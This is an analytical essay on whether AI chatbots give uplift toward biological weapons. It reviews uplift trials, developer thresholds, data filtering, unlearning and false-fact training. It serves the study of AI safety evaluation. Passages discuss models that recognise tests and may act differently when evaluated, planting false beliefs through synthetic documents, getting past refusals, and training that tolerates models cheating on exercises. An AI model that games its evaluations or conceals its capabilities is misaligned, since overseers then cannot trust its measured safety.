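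Finally, a wrong choice in a laboratory can stop all the work that depends on it, whereas a wrong answer in an exam loses only one mark. Suppose chatbots had helped only with growing cells, and had raised success there by a quarter, as the figures suggest. At best, that would have raised the share completing all three core tasks by a quarter, from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or about one extra person in a group of 77. A trial could easily miss an improvement that small, and an attacker would still be stuck at the hardest step.

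Neither study is a better guide overall. The computer study measures how well novices can answer questions that someone else has framed. The laboratory trial is closer to what a person would have to do, but it might understate how much chatbots can help. Righetti notes that participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that outside developers could need months to build tools that make it more useful.

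### People with training

If novices can't recognise bad advice, chatbots might be most useful to people who can. Anthropic has tested this with trained biologists and published the results in system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The participants wrote plans but did not carry them out.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that biologists with PhD-level training who used the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. In a 33-person trial described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), participants with the model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those without it. Even the best plans had faults that the assessors thought would keep them from being fully workable. So trained people with a strong chatbot still left mistakes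 in their plans that they either did not notice or could not fix.

An older OpenAI trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), compared 50 biology experts with 50 students, using a version of GPT-4. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the experts' larger gain is consistent with the idea that knowledge helps people use a chatbot's answers.

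However, training in biology does not protect people from a chatbot's errors outside their own field. In a small 2025 trial by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, graduate-trained biologists assessed a danger that was new to them. Those with a chatbot did slightly worse than those without, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The chatbot also misled some of them with claims it had made up. An "expert" in these trials is someone who knows the subject of the question, and most people, including most scientists, are novices on most questions about biological weapons.

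| Study | Bench or screen | Who took part | Models | With chatbot | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Bench | 153 novices | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Bench | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Screen | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Just over 17% accuracy | About 5% |
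| Anthropic (2026) | Screen | 33 people with PhD-level training | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.64 of the marks | 0.37 |

None of these trials tested trained biologists doing lab work. That is a serious gap, because they are the people most likely to spot a chatbot's mistakes and to have the manual skill to use its correct advice.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley's paradox is part of a larger argument in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She argues that biological weapons are difficult to develop because the work depends on skills that teams build up over years, and that secrecy and bad management can easily destroy those skills. Hear This Idea's podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, covers the difficulties and failures of well-funded state programmes. If well-funded specialists with the right documents failed, better access to documents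 should not make much difference to an amateur.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, argues that threat assessments overrate written knowledge and underrate both tacit knowledge and the difficulty of fitting the stages of a programme together. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working beside someone who already knows how. She writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn to handle liquids correctly.

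Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND. They argue that developers' safety assessments wrongly assume that tacit knowledge is indispensable. They think much so-called tacit knowledge can be put into words with enough effort. They describe people without formal training who completed difficult technical work, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his attack in 2011. They also questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about a demanding virology procedure, and judged that the models could guide a user through it accurately.

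SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak have since made a similar argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026). They argue that some misuse would need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists therefore rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

The Active Site trial supports Brent and McKelvey on one important point. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and a practised eye, and researchers had expected novices to find it hard. More than half of the people without chatbots managed it anyway, and about four-fifths of all participants passed the test of handling liquids. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing correctly from written information, which chatbots should be good at, but the models gave bad advice and most people failed. Wrong information was therefore part of the barrier, and developers can reduce it by improving their models.

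Ouagrham-Gormley's side can fairly reply that the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks that participants never had to join together. That left out much of what she believes defeats weapons programmes, yet only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. Brent and McKelvey's evidence about chatbots is also weaker than it sounds, because an expert who finds a transcript accurate already knows how to do the work. A novice would have to ask the right questions, notice any mistakes and then do everything by hand. The explosives case is a single success, which shows that an untrained person can sometimes do such work but not how many others tried and failed, and explosives are not living organisms.

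I think the two sides disagree less about the trials than about which of Sandbrink's three kinds of tacit knowledge matters most. The laboratory trial suggests that many novices can learn basic manual skills in a few weeks, with or without a chatbot. Experienced people also know small adjustments that they rarely write down. A chatbot can help with those only if its advice is right, because a novice will often not notice when it is wrong. That advice seems to be improving. None of these trials really tested the knowledge that comes from combining several fields, which is closest to what Ouagrham-Gormley has in mind.

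## Can a model's errors count as evidence that it is safe?

Before each release, an AI developer has to decide whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model's errors are part of the evidence, because advice that is wrong often enough should not lead anyone to a working weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer rely on this argument for novices and known weapons, but Anthropic still relies on it heavily for novel weapons.

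### The thresholds

Both companies describe in advance the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards. Each has a lower and a higher threshold, covering chemical as well as biological weapons. OpenAI's wording here comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | Roughly what the model could do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons |
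| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce expertise needed to make novel weapons |
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to create a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person |

At the lower level, the companies treat a model as dangerous unless they can show otherwise. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes several kinds of biological test. Afterwards the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave this sort of help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic has since released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it treated as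 having CB-1 capabilities even though it is not the company's most capable model. All these models make mistakes, but neither company thought the mistakes were enough to rule out the danger.

### What the newest system cards conclude

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, CB-2, but considered this judgement much less clear than before. In September it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

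Between those two releases, Anthropic changed the threshold, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change among its policy updates. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the wording went from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already provide significant uplift to such actors but do not meet the new threshold.

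Errors are stronger evidence of safety under the new wording. A model that is wrong a third of the time could still significantly help a team of experts who catch its mistakes, but it could not replace the experts.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's account of a test in which people with relevant expertise used the model on two research scenarios. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the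 model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that is only superficially relevant and overestimating how new an idea is. It also says the model is poorly calibrated about which technical details matter. A model with these faults could easily give a weak paper too much weight.

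Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the CB-2 threshold. But he asks what score would have put it over, and doubts that this method would show in advance that a model was about to cross. Unless that score is set beforehand, a developer can always cite the model's remaining errors as evidence that it is safe.

Anthropic has also cited a model's faults as a reason for lighter safeguards. In his earlier review, *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology but did not get filters as strict as Fable's. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 over-engineers because it wastes effort checking its own work and misjudges the scope of a task. Mowshowitz questioned this reasoning. Someone who knows the field could probably recognise and simplify an over-engineered plan, so over-engineering is a weaker safeguard than a mistake nobody notices. The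 decision matters because Opus 5 answers the biology requests that Fable's filters block, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Some of the errors may come from the tests themselves. Experts who tried Mythos 5.2 reported significant problems that may have come from particular products and tools rather than the model's ability, and that a software update could fix. On one automated task, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a million tokens, worth about $50 at the public price of its sister model, Fable 5.1. The scientists it was compared with worked for up to three hours, which would cost several times as much. A larger budget might have produced fewer mistakes.

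Evaluation awareness, in which a model identifies a situation as a possible test, is also increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), reports that this awareness appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result. Those audits did not test biology knowledge, and nothing published shows that Mythos 5.2 deliberately gets biology questions wrong. But a developer that counts errors as evidence of safety needs to show that the model was trying to answer correctly.

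### Ten steps

The argument that a model is safe because it makes errors is easiest to examine with a harmless project. Suppose someone builds a small boat by following ten steps from a chatbot, all of which must be right. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time on each step and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Small errors add up, which supports the argument, but a modest improvement in accuracy would be enough to defeat it.

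If errors at different steps aren't independent, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, rather than 35%. Suppose the chatbot gives one builder in ten instructions that are wrong throughout, and gives the other nine perfect ones. Each step is still right 90% of the time, but 90% of the boats float. If every set of instructions instead contains exactly one error, equally likely to be at any step, then no boat floats, although each step is still right 90% of the time.

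There is some evidence that a model's errors on repeated attempts at the same question are not independent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a set of 99 questions about real biological data, each of which Claude Mythos Preview tried five times. On the 76 questions that at least one human expert had solved, it almost always got all five attempts right or all five wrong, so its 82.6% average mostly reflects which questions it could answer rather than luck. If a model with this pattern failed one weapon builder at a given step, it would fail the others there too. However, these were separate questions rather than steps in one project, and Anthropic had the model analyze its own consistency.

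How reassuring a low success rate is depends on whether failures are independent. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they all fail because the chatbot repeats the same false claim, more attempts do not help until somebody finds the mistake. A falsehood that the chatbot imitates from many sources is therefore harder to overcome by trying again than a random error, but a single correction could remove the obstacle for everyone.

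Errors that people can notice and fix matter less. Suppose the chatbot again makes independent errors in 10% of steps, but the boat-builder catches and corrects a certain share of them.

| Share of errors the builder corrects | Chance that all ten steps end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |

If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a builder who corrects 90% of its errors gets the same result as a builder who corrects nothing but has a chatbot that is right 99% of the time. The user's knowledge can therefore matter as much as the model's accuracy, and an error rate measured on the model alone can't show how much the errors protect anyone.

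It also matters whether a mistake shows up in time to fix it. A builder who cuts a plank to the wrong length will see that it doesn't fit and cut another, but may not discover that a glue isn't waterproof until the boat is in the water. If mistakes in seven of the ten steps show up in time to fix, only mistakes in the other three can sink the boat, and the chance of success rises to 0.9³, or 73%.

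All these figures assume that people carry out correct instructions correctly. If a beginner does each step properly only 80% of the time, the chance of success is 11% even with a perfect chatbot. In the laboratory trial of novices, very few people completed the core tasks with or without chatbots, which suggests that this limit can be large. Because the limit comes from the person, it shouldn't be counted as protection provided by the model's errors.

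### Objections and replies

Newer models make fewer errors, which is the most obvious objection to treating errors as evidence of safety. SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models gave better laboratory advice than those in the 2025 trial. A defender can answer that some kinds of error decline more slowly than others. Mythos 5.2 apparently saved experts almost twice as much work as Opus 5.5, but the reports still scored no higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Judgement may improve more slowly than recall and calculation, but the published scores cover too few models to show whether any such gap will last.

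A model may also be right where the literature is wrong. For example, Mythos Preview succeeded about 30% of the time on the 23 bioinformatics questions that none of the human experts could solve. Anthropic checked the answers against verifiable properties of the data rather than a scientist's interpretation. If a model can solve such questions, errors in published papers are a weaker barrier than they seem.

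But the model had the data and the software to analyse it. With a disputed claim about a weapon, it would usually have only the published text and no way to run the experiment. It also typically answered the hard questions correctly in only one or two of five attempts. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of including a right answer, but the user still has to recognise it. A novice who checked the right answer against a faulty paper might well reject it.

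Tests also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out only in 2026. Later that year, Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. Developers can run shorter tests on every model and act before a threshold is clearly reached, as both companies have done at the lower level. That would be harder at the higher level, where the judgement on Mythos 5.1 depended on the opinions of a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

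Expert trials are still the best evidence for the argument that a model is safe because it is unreliable. If skilled people use a model for 16 hours and their reports remain unworkable, the remaining faults are ones that they did not notice or could not fix. This is much better evidence than a score on an exam, where nobody tries to correct the model. Expert trials also test the right people, since scientists may misuse models. In September, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

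### Testing a model on misleading sources

None of the evaluations described so far measures how a model handles deliberately misleading sources on dual-use biology, and no developer or outside group appears to have published one that does. Among the closest studies, Alyukov and colleagues used real propaganda about alleged laboratories but asked about history and politics. Laurent and colleagues planted errors in laboratory protocols but told the model to look for an error. Alber and colleagues planted false medical claims in training text but did not test documents that a chatbot finds by searching.

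Researchers could run such a test on harmless subjects where anyone can check the answer by trying it, such as baking, beekeeping or bicycle repair. They might write 200 questions, half on popular subjects and half on obscure ones, since false pages have more influence where good ones are scarce. For each question they would prepare five short documents supporting the true answer, and a matched set identical except for one plausible false claim. The model would then answer each question several times, in separate conversations, with no documents, with the true set, with the altered set and with a mixture of the two.

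The main measure would be how many answers change. Suppose the model gets 160 of the 200 questions right with the true documents, and 48 of those 160 (30%) change to the false answer with the altered ones. If eight of the 160 also change to the false answer when the researchers repeat the test with the true documents, ordinary inconsistency accounts for 5 of the 30 percentage points and the altered documents account for the other 25.

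The researchers would also ask the model to report its confidence. In the example, 112 answers (56%) are still right with the altered documents, assuming that no wrong answers become right. If the model's average confidence is 84%, it is overconfident by 28 points, and its users get no warning. A safer model might be misled just as often but report only 60% confidence.

With the mixed documents, the researchers would record whether the answer covers the disagreement, which sources support each side, and a reason for preferring one. They should also include sets with no disagreement, to catch models that invent disputes. Another test would compare five independent reports with five copies of one report. A model that treats the two sets alike makes the same mistake as the analyst who counted each Soviet statement about Sverdlovsk as new evidence.

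Good results on beekeeping would not prove that a model handles dual-use biology well. A developer could privately repeat the test on routine laboratory work, with answers from practising scientists, and publish only the rates, without revealing which technical claims are sound. A model that accepts false documents is not necessarily safer, because it may still give accurate help to an attacker who happens to have accurate documents, while misleading clinicians and arms-control analysts who have false ones.

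### Critiques of the tests

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the early studies. One of the four studies they tabulated had between nine and 12 participants and made no comparison with the internet. Two others, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without stating the sample size. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular concern, though they left open what future models might do.

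Their conclusion about the models is out of date, since trained biologists have scored much higher on planning tasks using newer ones. But their main criticism of method still applies. They argued that researchers should study the whole chain from an idea to physical harm, because access to information is only an early stage. The ten-step calculation is a crude version of this analysis, and its result depends heavily on the links between steps, which nobody has measured.

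In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), mostly from Amazon, tried to turn companies' thresholds into criteria that a study can test. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One criterion covers the reliability of instructions, and a model meets it if its help leads to success "across users with a given frequency". Evidence could then contradict the argument that a model is safe because its instructions are unreliable, provided that someone chooses the frequency beforehand.

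Gupta and colleagues also ran a study with non-experts, defined for biology as people with at least one relevant college course but no completed degree. Some participants wrote a plan with a search engine, some wrote one with a model, and others wrote one without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the model's instructions were rated as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Separating new plans from revised ones is useful because a model that makes too many errors to write a good plan may still spot faults in somebody else's.

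The graders rated each stage of a plan as well as the plan's overall chance of success, so researchers could multiply the stage ratings and compare the product with the overall rating. A large gap would suggest that specialists do not think of the stages as independent.

### What developers have to disclose

Outsiders can judge these arguments only if developers report enough about their tests. Under STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers published in 2025, developers should report how each chemical or biological test relates to a threat, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how people performed on the same test. They should also state what result would have overturned their conclusion, as Mowshowitz asked about CB-2. Gupta and colleagues report that, according to STREAM's creators, no model report met all the criteria. Some companies publish much less. When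 Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it had run an uplift trial but gave no figures.

Full publication could be dangerous, since a detailed list of a model's errors would help people correct them. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable proposed publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details only with selected recipients. European law comes close to this arrangement. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice names chemical and biological weapons among the risks to assess. Companies that sign it send a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but need to publish a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

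California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove details to protect public safety or trade secrets. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims.

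SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, whether that information is true or false. If a model corrected a published technical error, its answer might no longer count as public information, and a developer that checked answers only against the literature would probably record the correction as a mistake.

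## Does removing or falsifying training material work?

Developers can also deliberately make a model less useful to an attacker by changing its training text. They can remove dangerous material (data filtering) or add falsehoods (false-fact training). The evidence for filtering is considerably better, though most of it comes from small models and harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

### How a filter works

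A filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents, so most of the sorting must use little compute. The best-documented example is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The filter first checked each document against a list of specialist terms. To build the list, the researchers had a language model pick out terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology, then kept the 6,178 that turned up disproportionately often in those papers. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. A small program trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then scored each remaining document, and the filter removed any that scored above a chosen threshold. This second step took less than 1%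 of the computing needed to train the model.

A filter can miss a dangerous document or remove a harmless one. The word list alone caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but in the more realistic of two tests, 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The second step, a scoring program, restores many of these. In the final phase of training, the list flagged 9.4% of documents, and the scoring program restored nearly half of them.

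To measure the effect of filtering, researchers train two models the same way, one on all the text and one on the filtered text. They compare the models' scores on harmless questions close to the removed subject and on questions about other subjects. Guessing gets 25% on a four-option test, so the useful figure is how much of the score above 25% is lost.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data at Anthropic. Accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Anthropic reports this as a 33% reduction, which is correct but sounds larger than a 2.9-point fall in accuracy. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, prose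 and code did not drop significantly.

The Anthropic team also found that a filter can score well in tests and still fail in use. They had no labelled documents, so they tested their filters on documents written by a language model. The most accurate filter needed too much computation to run on everything, so they tried using it to recheck documents that a lighter filter had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the machine-written test documents.

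### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. In the main phase, they filtered with the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of about 410 million documents. They then repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount. In the final phase, which had more scientific text, a "strong" filter removed 9.4% of documents and a "weak" one removed 5.0%.

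| Test | Unfiltered model | Weakly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| Dual-use biology, without guessable questions | 43.2% | 33.9% |
| General knowledge | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 55.2% | 55.8% |

About a third of the questions in the benchmark, WMDP-Bio, are guessable. Three other models answered all of these correctly from the options alone, and choosing the longest option scores 46% on the whole benchmark. On the questions that were not guessable, filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The strong filter did no better than the weak one.

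In a harder version of the test, the models rated each answer separately and could not compare the options. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance, but the unfiltered model scored only 36%, so filtering could not lower the score much. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models did worse only because they were unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. After practice on nearly 100,000 documents of such questions, the filtered and unfiltered models both improved by about two points, and the gap remained.

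The claim of no side effects covers only subjects outside biology, which is narrower than the table suggests. The researchers measured school and college biology separately, and left virology and medical genetics out of that measure because they overlap with the dual-use questions. Any loss of ordinary virology knowledge would therefore not have counted as a side effect, although clinicians and vaccine researchers would notice it first.

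The benchmark covers some legitimate knowledge. One question is why historians and microbiologists find it hard to tell a natural epidemic from a deliberate attack. An arms-control analyst asking about Sverdlovsk would want a chatbot to answer that well, but the experiment counts a wrong answer as a success for the filter. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the removed documents, out of caution, so outsiders can't check how much historical material the filter removed along with the science.

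Filtering's main advantage was its durability. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods. The researchers concede that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, so filtering is better understood as a delay than as a permanent barrier.

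The main weakness of filtering training data is that the model can still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. The two methods worked best together, but no combination withstood the team's strongest attack.

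How much this matters depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without a chatbot. They also see a possible benefit for developers who control access to their models. These developers could filter the training data, then connect only trusted users to a database of the sensitive material. A vetted vaccine researcher would get answers based on selected documents, while other users would get a model trained without that material.

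For everyone else, filtering could make the literature's errors matter more. *ClashEval* found that models were more likely to accept a wrong document when they were unsure of their own answer. A filtered model is likely to be unsure about much of virology, so it may be less able to reject a false page that a search turns up. None of the filtering studies tested this.

### Finer filters and current practice

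A model can learn from small amounts of text scattered through its training data. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. This is one reason why Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They aimed to remove a dangerous sentence from an otherwise harmless article and keep the rest.

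One study tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, because models large enough to have dangerous abilities were too expensive to train. Its largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, that model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of about 30. Both methods had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers, but these models were far smaller than the ones behind current chatbots.

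The filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. Rathi and Radford present this as a success because medicine was their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The result also shows how thoroughly a filter could remove what a doctor needs if a developer drew its boundary in the wrong place.

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of text, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The paper treats it as an open question whether the results from text models apply to these models.

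It is hard to tell how much today's chatbots depend on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention it, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how well it worked. Reflection AI mentions filtering out personal data and sexual content for its Beam model, and leaves detection tailored to particular harms for future models.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove knowledge a model has already learned. One approach is to run training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Another is to find the internal patterns that represent the knowledge and disrupt them, as circuit breaking does. Both are much cheaper than training a new model, and they can be used on existing models.

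Attempts to make trained models unlearn material have had disappointing results. O'Brien and colleagues describe current methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to major side effects and difficult to evaluate. In their experiments, circuit breaking matched or beat filtering on some tests of the finished model, but further training quickly undid it, even when done for a harmless purpose. Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times as durable as a leading unlearning method. Filtering probably lasts longer because unlearning mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model never learned it.

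### Planting false facts

False-fact training goes further and tries to replace the true knowledge with false information. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it adds anything to filtering. They had a language model rewrite about 24,000 dual-use biology papers into two versions, one with subtle errors that a non-expert would miss and the other thoroughly scrambled. They then mixed the false papers into the final phase of training.

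Overall, the false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They slightly slowed the models' recovery of the knowledge on one kind of test, but they often raised the models' scores on dual-use questions. The researchers suspect that text in the style of biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests, and that rewriting each paper separately did not produce a coherent set of false beliefs.

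Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, an Anthropic project, had got better results by training a model on many documents that told one consistent false story. They started with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then listed the kinds of document that would mention the claim, such as news reports or textbook chapters, and wrote and revised them. In the main experiments, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further on 40,000 of these documents. In one example, the retrained model gave 450°F as the oven temperature for cakes, which is 100 degrees too hot.

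The researchers use "belief" to mean only that a model behaves consistently with a claim in many settings. Their models did so for a wide range of false claims, but not for the most absurd ones. One retrained model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the true law when given descriptions of both.

Wang and colleagues also taught models false information on four dangerous topics, only some of them related to biology. The models still refused at first, but almost always gave the false version once the researchers got past the refusals. General ability stayed roughly the same, but a standard safety score fell from 0.96 to 0.90. One kind of attack that had failed on the original model also succeeded on the retrained ones, though they then gave only the false information. The planted errors therefore offered protection when refusals failed, but seem to have weakened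 the refusals slightly.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deep such beliefs go by planting 24 false claims of varying plausibility in a larger model. The model used most of them in loosely related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs from a false oven temperature. It usually still held to them after four rounds of argument with another model, and after the researchers told it that it had just learned something false. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were much more fragile.

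Slocum and colleagues also planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a model, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier identified most planted falsehoods it had not seen before, except for some of the most plausible, which concerned recent events. So a model may repeat a planted claim confidently while its internal activity still contains some sign that the claim is false.

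*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes a fact just because they trained it to. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls measurement the core problem, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs that can be checked.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer resources, in which a model learns to accept whatever facts its instructions contain. This works better than telling an ordinary model the false fact, but the model abandons the fact when a user challenges it over several turns. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on training exercises as acceptable. They hoped this would keep a model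 that later learned to cheat from misbehaving more widely, but it did not. The experiment did not involve weapons, but it suggests that training a model on a claim does not reliably produce the behaviour that should follow from it.

### The proposal to seed models with errors

In 2023, before most of this evidence existed, Christopher Rodriguez made the case for using planted falsehoods against bioterrorism. His essay, *How Can We Stop Large Language Models from Being Used for Biological Terrorism?*, was a project for a course on pandemics run by the training organisation BlueDot. He argued that people can get round both refusals and filtering, and that both take a lot of labour and make models less useful to ordinary users. He therefore proposed that developers also plant errors on dangerous subjects, and suggested that some errors might lead plotters to attract the authorities' attention.

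The advantage he stressed most was that planted errors would stay in the model's answers even after users had got past its refusals or given it extra information. Wang and colleagues' results support the claim about refusals, at least for four topics, but the claim about extra information is doubtful. Models often change their answers to match a document they are given, and Wang and colleagues say they had not thoroughly tested the effect of contradictory information. They thought that a model working with outside sources for a long time might gradually correct itself.

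Seeding would also take more work than Rodriguez expected. The successful experiments used between 10,000 and 40,000 documents for each false fact, so 100 planted errors would take one to four million documents. A language model can write them cheaply, but experts would have to check that the errors were consistent with one another and actually wrong. The developer would then have a list matching each planted error to the truth, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

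The effect on legitimate biology depends on how far the errors spread. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, models trained on false capitals also gave wrong answers that were not in the false statements. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post, reports that planting a false fact in a model with three billion weights also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with eight billion weights mostly kept its unrelated beliefs but did not always adjust the related ones. Wang and colleagues found no drop in college chemistry performance after planting false chemistry, but call this result preliminary. Errors may therefore spread less in larger models, although nobody has shown this for virology.

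Who receives the errors matters as much as how far they spread. A developer might plant the wrong oven temperature to spoil the cake of one person among 1,000 who ask. If 30% of them check a cookbook, about 700 cakes burn. The target's cake is among them unless he checks too, and a person with a serious plan may well be more careful than average. Planting the error makes much more sense if the chatbot also refuses to discuss ovens, because then only people who get past the refusal see the false temperature.

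That is the best argument for seeding, but it works only where a subject can be separated completely from permitted ones. In dual-use biology, a fact that could help someone make a weapon often helps to answer a permitted question too. Vetted scientists may also use the same underlying model as the public, as with Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, so the errors would reach people who had permission to ask.

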